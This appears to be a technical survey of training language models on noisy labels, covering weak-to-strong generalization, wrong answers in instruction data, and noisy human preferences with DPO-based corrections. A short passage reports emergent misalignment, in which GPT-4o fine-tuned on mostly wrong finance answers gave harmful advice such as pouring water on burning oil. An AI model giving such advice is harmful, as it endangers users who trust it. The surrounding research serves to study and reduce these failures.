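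The square limit seems to conflict with *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, in which a student can classify well after training on labels that are barely better than guesses, probably because the two results measure error differently. A student that predicts 0.02 times the true function has a very poor squared error of 0.96, but its predictions have the right sign everywhere, so it gets every yes/no classification right.

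### What pretraining adds

These students either start with good features or never learn any. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) instead studies a small image network that learns features from a random start, supervised by a linear model. Each input contains a noise patch and two signal patches, whose signals can be easy or hard. Hard signals appear with either a positive or a negative sign, so a linear model's responses to them cancel out, and the model is right only half the time on inputs with only hard signals. The student can use a separate filter for each sign.

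The proof requires enough inputs that contain both kinds of signal, as in the overlap explanation. With plentiful data, the student corrects many wrong labels early in training. In simulations, its error returned to near the supervisor's when it was trained until it fitted every label. With scarce data, a student that fits every label can still generalize well if the dataset isn't too small.

Yao and colleagues offer a theory of why their students needed pretraining to beat their supervisors. It covers tasks that depend on a single direction in feature space and have no simple trend to follow. A random start is almost perpendicular to the right direction (with 10,000 features, the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.01), and training makes no progress from there even with true labels. Pretraining starts the student close enough to the right direction that training on weak labels moves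 it closer. The proof guarantees this only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for the three activation functions they calculated, but in simulations it worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

Their central inequality guarantees this pull toward the truth only down to a distance of φ/μ, where φ bounds the supervisor's bias and μ measures how strongly the true task pulls. The pull vanishes at the supervisor, so a supervisor inside the region where the inequality holds must already be within φ/μ of the truth. The inequality can therefore guarantee a gain only over a supervisor outside the region, and a student that starts inside is already closer to the truth than that supervisor. In this model, the student's advantage comes from pretraining, and the weak labels mostly preserve or refine it.

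Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has narrowed the right direction down to a subspace of s dimensions, so the weak labels only have to identify a direction within it. With 10,000 features, s = 100 and a moderately difficult task, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples, while the supervisor needed about 10 billion (ignoring constants and logarithms). The theorem shows that a skill can transfer with far fewer examples than the supervisor needed, but not that the student will surpass its supervisor, because the student's guaranteed accuracy in finding the direction is limited by the supervisor's.

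Awano and Suzuki also prove that the weakly supervised student keeps its other skills, while ordinary fine-tuning on true labels damages skills similar to the new one. But the two procedures use different inputs as well as different labels, and the weakly supervised student trains on inputs from its own pretrained distribution, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are safer. They tested their theory only on synthetic data.

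Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers that Falcon 7B had written in the style of a pirate. GPT-3.5 learned the style but could no longer find rhymes for "instruct". The researchers' remedy is to show the strong model some weak answers in its prompt, have it write new answers, and train on those. With this method, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, where Falcon had named John Wayne. They report that the method also worked with GPT-4o-mini and on mathematical reasoning.

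Their theorem shows that fine-tuning can't fully remove the errors when both the weak labels and the original model are biased. A smaller gain is still possible, because a compromise between two models with different errors can be more accurate than either.

### Where the predictions differ

In every explanation, the student learns the true pattern more easily than the supervisor's errors. A general limit on the student's capacity doesn't guarantee this, which may be why LoRA brought no improvement in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The explanations differ in what should happen when training continues or the dataset grows:

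| Explanation | Longer training | More weak labels | Evidence from pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | Harmless once the student reaches its best fit | Help | Gains grew with disagreement in Burns and colleagues' experiments |
| Overlap | No clear prediction | Help if they include overlapping inputs | Gains tracked estimated overlap |
| Early stopping | Eventually harmful | No prediction, since the theory assumes unlimited data | Indirect: stopping early helped some of Burns and colleagues' students |
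| Limited labels | No effect after convergence | Eventually harmful | A distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues found this pattern |
| Pretraining | Gains level off | No clear prediction | Gains appeared during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo |

The evidence from language models doesn't favour a single explanation. Burns and colleagues' reward models got worse within one epoch, which can't be explained by a theory that considers only the best fit within a fixed set of functions. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation either, since many of their students beat their supervisors at the end of training. The exact exponents and thresholds hold only in the simplified models.

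### Choosing a supervisor

If the student filters out some errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 0.30 and the student can express only 0.05 of it, while supervisor B has an error of 0.15 and the student can express 0.12 of it. If the student can also express the truth exactly, it ends with an error of 0.05 after learning from A and 0.12 after learning from B.

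Li and Cai (2026) worked this out for linear students and squared loss in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Weighting several supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, because it may nearly discard a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

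No amount of unlabelled data can settle the choice. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the resulting students are identical, but the true function differs. Learning from the first supervisor raises the error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other.

A small number of correct labels can resolve this. Because the students here are linear, training on a mixture of labels gives the same mixture of the separately trained students. The correct labels are needed only to compare these students, so the number required depends on how the students differ, not on the size of their feature space. With three supervisors, there are at most two independent differences to measure. The result doesn't hold exactly for full fine-tuning, where mixing labels isn't the same as mixing students, but someone choosing between supervisors can still train one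 student on each supervisor's labels and compare the students on a small clean test set.

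## Wrong answers in instruction data

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model to carry out requests. Each training example pairs an instruction with an answer, which the model learns to predict one token at a time. The label is therefore a whole text, and every token in it contributes to the loss. Unlike a class label, an answer can be partly wrong, with one false sentence among nineteen true ones. It can also contain a slip in one step of reasoning, answer a different question, or be true but badly written. Researchers call all of these noise, so noise rates from different papers are hard to compare.

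Suppose a 200-token solution to a maths problem contains the line "12 × 7 = 82, and 82 + 5 = 87". The final answer is wrong, so someone who checks final answers counts the whole example as noise. But the addition is correct given the wrong product, and only one or two tokens are mistaken, so the token-level noise rate is about 1%.

### Repairing short answers

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *RobustFT*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for two epochs on five sets of questions, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers wrong. Many of the answers were a single option, so these tasks are close to classification. Each group of three numbers gives the accuracy at 30%, 50% and 70% noise:

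| Dataset | Untuned model | Ordinary fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
| ARC (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
| FPB (financial news) | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

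When 30% of the answers were wrong, ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse on every dataset except FPB. The study has no run on fully correct answers, so it doesn't show how much the errors reduced accuracy.

RobustFT cleans the data in three steps:

1. The model answers each question directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and criticizing its own reasoning. If the given answer is consistent with these two, the example counts as clean.
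2. For each remaining question, the model answers once more with the most similar clean examples in its prompt. A further prompt compares this answer with the reasoned one and writes a new label.
3. The method keeps the half of the relabelled examples in which the model was most confident, and fine-tunes on these and the clean ones.

Without the first step's consistency check, accuracy on MMLU at 30% noise falls from 68.2% to 65.3%, the same as the untuned model. RobustFT's accuracy there hardly depends on the noise rate, probably because the model's own knowledge decides most of the labels. That has a cost when the given labels are worse than the model's. On FPB, a simpler baseline that trains on the model's own answers scored 82.8% at every noise rate, which beats RobustFT at 50% and 70% noise. (Luo and colleagues also report RobustFT's last FPB score as 73.2% in another table, which would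 put it below the untuned model.)

### Bad advice in long answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers about coding, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the answers were wrong, either obviously or subtly. Another language model then graded the fine-tuned model's answers to about 100 new questions in each field. The table shows how many answers it graded poor or dangerous when the training errors were obvious.

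| Wrong training answers | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Ouyang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that performance and safety can collapse once 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, and they call the effect of such shares insignificant in their results section. The number of answers graded "excellent" did fall at low noise. In finance it went from 89 for the untuned model to 16 with 10% wrong answers, 14 with 25% and 17 with 50%. Because the number barely changed between 10% and 50%, the drop more likely came from the fine-tuning itself, which may have taught a plainer style. They did not run the fine-tuning on fully correct answers, which would have tested this.

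The study also tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on wrong answers in one narrow field makes a model give harmful answers elsewhere. After training on finance data with 90% obvious errors, GPT-4o told a user to pour water on burning oil. It gave harmful answers to 22.5% of unrelated questions at that noise rate, 9.5% at 75% noise, and none at 50% or below. With subtle errors, the figures at the same noise rates were 38.9%, 5.0% and zero. Training on bad code caused no such harm at any noise rate. In this experiment, the harm therefore began somewhere above 50% wrong answers, though a benchmark this small could miss rare failures at lower rates.

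### Wrong solutions that still teach

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. They had Gemma 2 27B write 64 solutions to each problem, and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the right-answer solutions, the wrong-answer solutions, or solutions written by people. These are the peak test accuracies:

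| Task | Model | Human solutions | Wrong final answers | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B | none available | 21% | 38% |

Countdown asks for a sum that reaches a target using each given number exactly once.

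The comparison with human solutions reflects differences in style as well as correctness. When Gemma 2 27B reworded the human solutions to MATH problems without changing their content, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma trained on them scored 37%, compared with 30% on the originals and 34% on correct-answer solutions that Gemma 2 27B wrote itself. Comparing right and wrong solutions from the same writer tests the effect of correctness more directly. In that comparison, training on solutions with wrong final answers did not lower the score on GSM8K but lowered it by 17 points on Countdown.

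The wrong solutions also contained a lot of correct work. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions that reached the right answer. One of these used overlapping cases to count the ways to choose four courses and reached the correct total of 9 by accident.

To test the effect of truly bad reasoning, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these with right-answer solutions to MATH problems. Gemma 2 2B reached 23% accuracy when trained on no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were. The untuned model solved 12%, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. According to Chandra and colleagues, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) similarly found that models tolerate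 many isolated miscalculations but few logical errors that spoil every later step.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with the GPT-4o results. Arithmetic slips occur at different places in different solutions, with correct steps around them. Bad financial advice can be wrong throughout, and thousands of such answers share a pattern of carelessness with the user's money, which a model can learn in a single epoch.

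The task and the model's starting ability matter too. GPT-4o already gave acceptable answers to nearly every question, so it had little to learn from the fine-tuning data, and making a quarter of the answers bad was not enough to override its existing ability. Gemma 2 2B had to learn from the data, and it lost 5 of its 23 points when a quarter of the solutions were thoroughly flawed. On Countdown, one wrong operation ruins the result, which may be why wrong solutions were so much less useful there.

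### True answers that the model did not know

Correct answers in fine-tuning data can also do harm. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixes of known and unknown facts, always with the correct answers.

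The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned only a small part of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and it now gave more wrong answers to other questions, which Gekhman and colleagues count as hallucinations. They fitted this relation to the results:

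test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u the same for unknown facts. Take a dataset that is half known and half unknown. When the model has fitted 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones, the formula gives 39.8%. When it has fitted everything, it gives 36.4%. After training on unknown facts alone, accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% at the end. Even on questions that the model had reliably answered before, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

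Unknown facts thus resemble random label errors, since the model has to learn each one separately and the damage comes late in training. Cleaning methods can't easily tell the two apart. RobustFT would probably treat a true fact the model doesn't know as an error, and might replace it with the model's wrong guess.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 15 points on held-out facts that the model had known, while training on known facts alone hardly lowered it. They then invented new facts to find the cause. Learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece led the model to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about places with random codes for names did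 almost no harm, even with a million new facts. So new facts seem to damage old ones that the model represents in a similar way, and a shortage of capacity is a poor explanation.

Self-distillation was the most effective remedy. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and then trained the model on all the facts while penalizing differences between its output probabilities and the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Accuracy on old facts was 91% with self-distillation, compared with 78% to 84% with LoRA, weight decay and other limits on weight changes. Training only the attention layers is simpler if the new facts don't matter. With that method, the model learned the task and 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% of the old ones.

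Self-distillation and attention-only training also reduced forgetting on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training, though attention-only training made the answers somewhat worse. Mixing old facts into the new data works less well. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that it only partly stops fine-tuning from eroding existing knowledge.

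### Choosing tokens and examples

If only some tokens in an answer are useful, training can skip the others. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, give each answer token the score

loss under the base model − loss under a reference model,

where the reference model has already had some fine-tuning. A token whose loss drops from 2.0 to 0.5 scores 1.5 and stays. One that drops from 0.10 to 0.05 scores 0.05, because the base model could predict it anyway, and training ignores it. They kept the top 60% of tokens across 50,000 examples. In their "self-evolving" version, they cleaned the data in portions and updated the reference model after each one.

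Llama 3.2 3B averaged 49.9 over seven benchmarks when trained on all tokens, 49.4 when trained on a random 60% of them, and 53.0 with self-evolving cleaning. The gain was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for Mistral 7B. For the 3B model, most of the gain came from two benchmarks, one on common misconceptions and one with questions in several languages, and the MMLU score fell slightly.

Pang and colleagues describe this as a noisy-label problem, but by noise they mean uninformative text, not false statements. The score can't be used to detect false statements, because if the reference model has learned a false claim from its training data, the claim's tokens have a large drop in loss and get a high score.

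The same gap exists for whole examples. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures of data quality: the example's length, the ratio of answer length to prompt length, the rarity of the answer's words, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. They sorted the examples by each measure, split them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens, and trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on each group. The ratio of answer length to prompt length was the most reliable predictor of how well the models predicted held-out answers. When they removed the examples with the highest ratios, similarity in meaning lost much of its apparent value.

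That result follows partly from the setup, since a group with longer answers and the same total length has more tokens to learn from. Each run also used one random seed and a tenth of the data. None of the four measures checks whether an answer is true, so a long, confident and false answer can rank near the top.

### Errors in the instruction

Garbled instructions do much less harm than wrong answers. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, garbled up to all of the instructions in a set of 122,806 examples. They dropped function words, misspelled words, or shuffled, deleted, replaced or inserted about a quarter of the words, and left the answers intact. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.8% before fine-tuning, 78.1% after training on the original instructions and 78.6% after training on garbled ones. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 80.2%, 82.3% and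 82.0%. Some of the other comparisons are not very informative because fine-tuning hardly changed the score. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, scored 74.3% on MMLU in every case.

The likely reason is that instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer, so the model isn't trained to produce the garbled words. The rest of the prompt also often shows what the task is. Typing and grammar errors in the inputs had similarly small effects on GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2. Garbling can still matter if it removes the word that defines the task. When Alajrami and colleagues replaced "correct" with "following" in a question about which sentence has the correct order of adjectives, a fine-tuned model answered wrongly.

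## Noisy and conflicting human preferences

Many requests have no single right answer that a developer could put into instruction data. Developers therefore also show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these pairs to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A label is wrong if the worse answer is marked as better, but people often disagree about which answer is better.

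### How often people agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examines two datasets that keep each annotator's judgment. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators favoured opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs for which nobody had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

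Other estimates count how often a choice differs from a reference, such as an expert's judgment. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists published error rates of 19% to 37% for people judging chatbot answers and 21% to 27% for reward models judging summaries of Reddit posts. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels are wrong in HH, Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

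Estimates of label noise in human preferences depend on whose verdicts are treated as correct. In a test with 209 pairs, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that trained in-house experts agreed with GPT-4 on 64% of pairs, while annotators hired from the general public agreed with it on 44%. If GPT-4's verdicts were treated as correct, 56% of the public's labels would be wrong, but some of those labels may reflect different preferences rather than mistakes.

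Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores annotators gave to answers to similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the median annotator gave scores that conflicted by at least 15 points on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated. In PluriHarms, another dataset, the share was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts are not identical.

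### Mistakes, close calls and differences in taste

Zhang and colleagues also read pairs on which annotators had disagreed and recorded the likely reasons. One pair could have several.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
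| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The paper concludes that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Its table may overstate this, because a reader looking for a sensible reason can probably find one even for a careless click. The three researchers who assigned the reasons agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6.

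A careless error is a choice the annotator would change on a second look. In a close call, the two answers are about equally good, so choices vary and a wrong one does little harm. Differences in taste or values remain however carefully people read. In one MultiPref example, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Some people want the long answer and others want the short one, and neither preference is a mistake.

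Such a pair has no single true label. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the short answer, a majority vote records "short is better" and discards the other 40 opinions. A cleaning method that treats those opinions as 40% noise has the same effect. Discarding them hardly matters for necklaces, but another MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and there it determines whose values the model follows. Removing disputed pairs is also common. For example, the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even training designed for diverse preferences loses this diversity if it ends by selecting one target answer from several acceptable ones.

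### What a reward model learns from inconsistent choices

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person picks A is

p = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the better answer 88% of the time when the two answers' scores differ by 2, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Inconsistent choices are therefore expected on close pairs, and a reward model needs to be trained on them to learn that the gap is small. A majority vote throws this information away.

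Careless errors have a different effect because they are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. If a share η of the labels flips at random, the better answer wins with probability

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p),

and the reward model learns a gap of ln(q/(1 − q)) instead of the true one. With 20% flips:

| True gap | Better answer wins, no flips | Better answer wins, 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
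| 0.2 | 55.0% | 53.0% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| Very large | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The noise preserves the order of the answers but shrinks large gaps the most. It also makes the learned gaps inconsistent. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. In the noisy data, each of these gaps shrinks to 0.99, which implies that A is about 1.97 above C, but the direct comparisons of A and C give 1.32. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so the reward model can only approximate them.

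Even a reward model that represents a split in opinion correctly can lead to a one-sided language model. The second stage of RLHF trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, the correct difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. When the two answers start out equally likely, β = 1 gives odds of 60 to 40 for the short answer. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

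In practice, reward models also don't represent disagreement between annotators correctly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between the predicted scores for two answers was 1.57 when annotators agreed on which was better and 1.34 when they strongly favoured opposite answers. Training on every annotator's scores made the gaps smaller overall but still did not separate the pairs that divided annotators from those they agreed on.

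### Which pairs dominate DPO training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let π be the model in training, π_ref the frozen reference model it started from, x the prompt, y_w the answer labelled better, and y_l the other one. Then

Δ = β · [ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))],

loss = −ln σ(Δ).

Δ plays the same role as the reward model's score gap. At β = 0.1, if training has made the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the other answer half as likely, Δ is 0.1 · ln 20 ≈ 0.30.

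The gradient of the loss weights each pair by σ(−Δ). Training begins with Δ = 0 for every pair, so the correct labels, which are the majority, outweigh the flipped ones at first. The flipped labels dominate later, as they do in classification. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels and the model has learned the true preferences with a gap of 4. Each correct pair then has Δ = 4 and a weight of 0.018, while each flipped pair has Δ = −4 and a weight of 0.982. The total weight is about 14 for the correct pairs and 196 for the flipped ones.

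If the model treats all pairs alike, the two sides balance at a gap of 1.39, the same shrunken value as in the reward model. A flexible model can instead memorize the flipped pairs individually.

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10% or 30% of pairs, the model's reward improved more slowly, as did its divergence from the reference model. With 40% swapped, lowering β did not restore performance to the level of clean training.

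### How much performance noise costs

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise by adding controlled errors to preference labels. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote summaries of Reddit posts and replies to users, and the reward model labeled pairs of these outputs. The researchers then corrupted the labels by flipping them at random, by sampling choices from a Bradley–Terry model, which errs mostly on close pairs, or by adding normally distributed errors to the scores. After DPO training, they computed the win rate, the share of test prompts for which the reward model scored the language model's output higher than its output before DPO.

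Below 30% noise, an extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% noise, where the win rate was above 50%, but the win rate fell below 50% when the labels were completely random. Strengthening regularization by raising β generally didn't help, and more dropout (randomly switching off units during training) made the results much worse. Dropping pairs on which a model had low confidence helped with some types of noise.

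The three types of noise did similar harm, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise rate matters and the type doesn't. That conclusion is too broad, because none of the errors they studied depended on a visible feature of the answers. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would produce errors that a model can learn as a rule, and in classification such errors did far more harm than random ones at the same rate.

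Im and Li worked out when random errors matter. In their idealized setting, a prompt's features fall into one of two clusters, and the better answer, a single token, depends on the cluster. The model trains for a limited number of steps. They proved that it ranks almost all new pairs correctly, even with noise approaching 50%, if the clusters are tight and far apart and there are enough training pairs. With looser clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as

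1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²),

where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Going from 20% to 40% noise therefore requires at least nine times as many pairs.

Im and Li used Llama 3.1 8B to test the prediction that label noise does more harm when the features of positive and negative examples are closer together. They used two sets of statements, one about wanting to remove safety precautions and the other about being willing to make acausal trades, which are deals with parties that one cannot communicate with. Each set contained statements that expressed the behaviour and statements that did not. The average features of these two groups were 5.1 apart for the safety behaviour and 18.3 apart for the trades. Accuracy fell at lower noise rates on the safety behaviour, as predicted. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and choosing a noise-robust method if it is small. Their data had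 consistent correct answers before noise was added, so the experiment is close to classification with randomly flipped labels and doesn't cover disagreement about long answers.

### Correcting the loss with an assumed flip rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels. It minimizes (1 − η)L + ηL′, where L is the DPO loss of a pair as labelled and L′ is its loss with the answers swapped. This stops the model from becoming very confident, but it doesn't undo the flips. If 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary DPO shrinks a very large true reward gap to 1.39, and cDPO with η = 0.2 shrinks it further, to 0.75.

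Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the plus sign with a minus and rescale. Their robust DPO (rDPO) minimizes

((1 − η)L − ηL′) / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over the label noise, the formula equals the loss on the true label. Let T be the DPO loss for the true order of the answers and F the loss for the false order. With probability 1 − η the label is right, and the formula gives ((1 − η)T − ηF)/(1 − 2η). With probability η it is flipped, and the formula gives ((1 − η)F − ηT)/(1 − 2η). In the average, F has the coefficient (−η(1 − η) + η(1 − η))/(1 − 2η) = 0, and T has the coefficient ((1 − η)² − η²)/(1 − 2η) = 1.

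rDPO corrects for flipped preference labels by combining the DPO loss on the given label with the DPO loss on the swapped label. When 20% of labels are flipped, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. If the model's implied reward is 2 higher for the truly preferred response than for the other, the DPO loss is 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the flipped one. The rDPO loss is then −0.54 if the given label is correct and 2.79 if it is flipped. It averages 0.13, the same as the DPO loss on the correct label, but it varies widely. Its standard deviation is 0.67 times the reward gap at 20% noise and 2.45 times the gap at 40%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, where η is the share of flipped labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

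Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose the loss

−ln((e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)), with a = η/(1 − η),

which they call unbiased DPO (UDPO). Apart from a constant, this is the negative log probability of the noisy label, so it amounts to the loss correction used in classification. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss and rejected it as biased, because its average differs from the clean loss. It still leads to the right solution when the flip rate is right, which is the sense in which Wang and colleagues call it unbiased.

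The losses differ most in how they treat pairs late in training. For the earlier example with 800 correct and 200 flipped pairs and a learned gap of 4, the pull of each group on the gap is:

| Loss, with η = 0.2 | Correct pairs push the gap up by | Flipped pairs push it down by | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14 | 196 | −182 |
| cDPO | −146 | 156 | −302 |
| rDPO | 281 | 263 | +18 |
| UDPO | 10.7 | 10.1 | +0.7 |

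Overall, rDPO pushes the model exactly as hard as 1,000 clean pairs would under DPO. But this net push is a small difference between two large opposing pushes, and the flipped pairs push harder than they do under DPO, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The flipped pairs may therefore do more damage if the model can memorize individual pairs. UDPO gives little weight to pairs that the model confidently ranks the other way. This would be risky if the model were confidently wrong at the start, but in DPO every gap starts at zero.

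In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test, with 40% of the preference labels flipped, the average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The setting was favourable because the flips were random and the pairs had clearly different scores. On the HH data, where the noise rate is unknown, an assumed rate of 10% worked best. For Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved the win rate by 51.2% and DPO by 45.8%, compared with the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

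### Down-weighting and relabelling suspicious pairs

Some methods don't need a flip rate. Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO minimizes

−β′ · ln(average of σ(Δ)^(1/β′)),

where the average runs over the pairs and β′ is a setting. This multiplies each pair's influence by a number proportional to σ(Δ)^(1/β′), which is small when the model disagrees with the label. In the example above, with β′ = 1, the correct pairs would outweigh the flipped ones by about 18 to 4.5. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimizing for the worst case, but the formula favours the version of the dataset that the model fits most easily. It is a gradual form of low-loss selection, and it has the same weakness when the model has already learned the errors.

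*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) summarizes three related methods. ROPO suppresses the gradients of highly uncertain pairs and alternates between training and filtering. R3M treats wrong labels as rare outliers, which fits careless errors but not cases where 40% of annotators hold the minority preference. PerpCorrect finds and corrects wrong labels by comparing the perplexity of the two answers in each pair, where perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model.

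Qu and colleagues' method trains a small network to weight each preference pair. They proved that the right weights can fully cancel the effect of noise, but the proof assumes clean preferences are available to learn them from. Their practical version has no clean preferences, so it translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights until the model gives consistent predictions for the original and reworded prompts. A model that always prefers the longer answer would pass this check perfectly. They tested the method on randomly flipped preferences and reported that its advantage was largest at medium and high noise rates.

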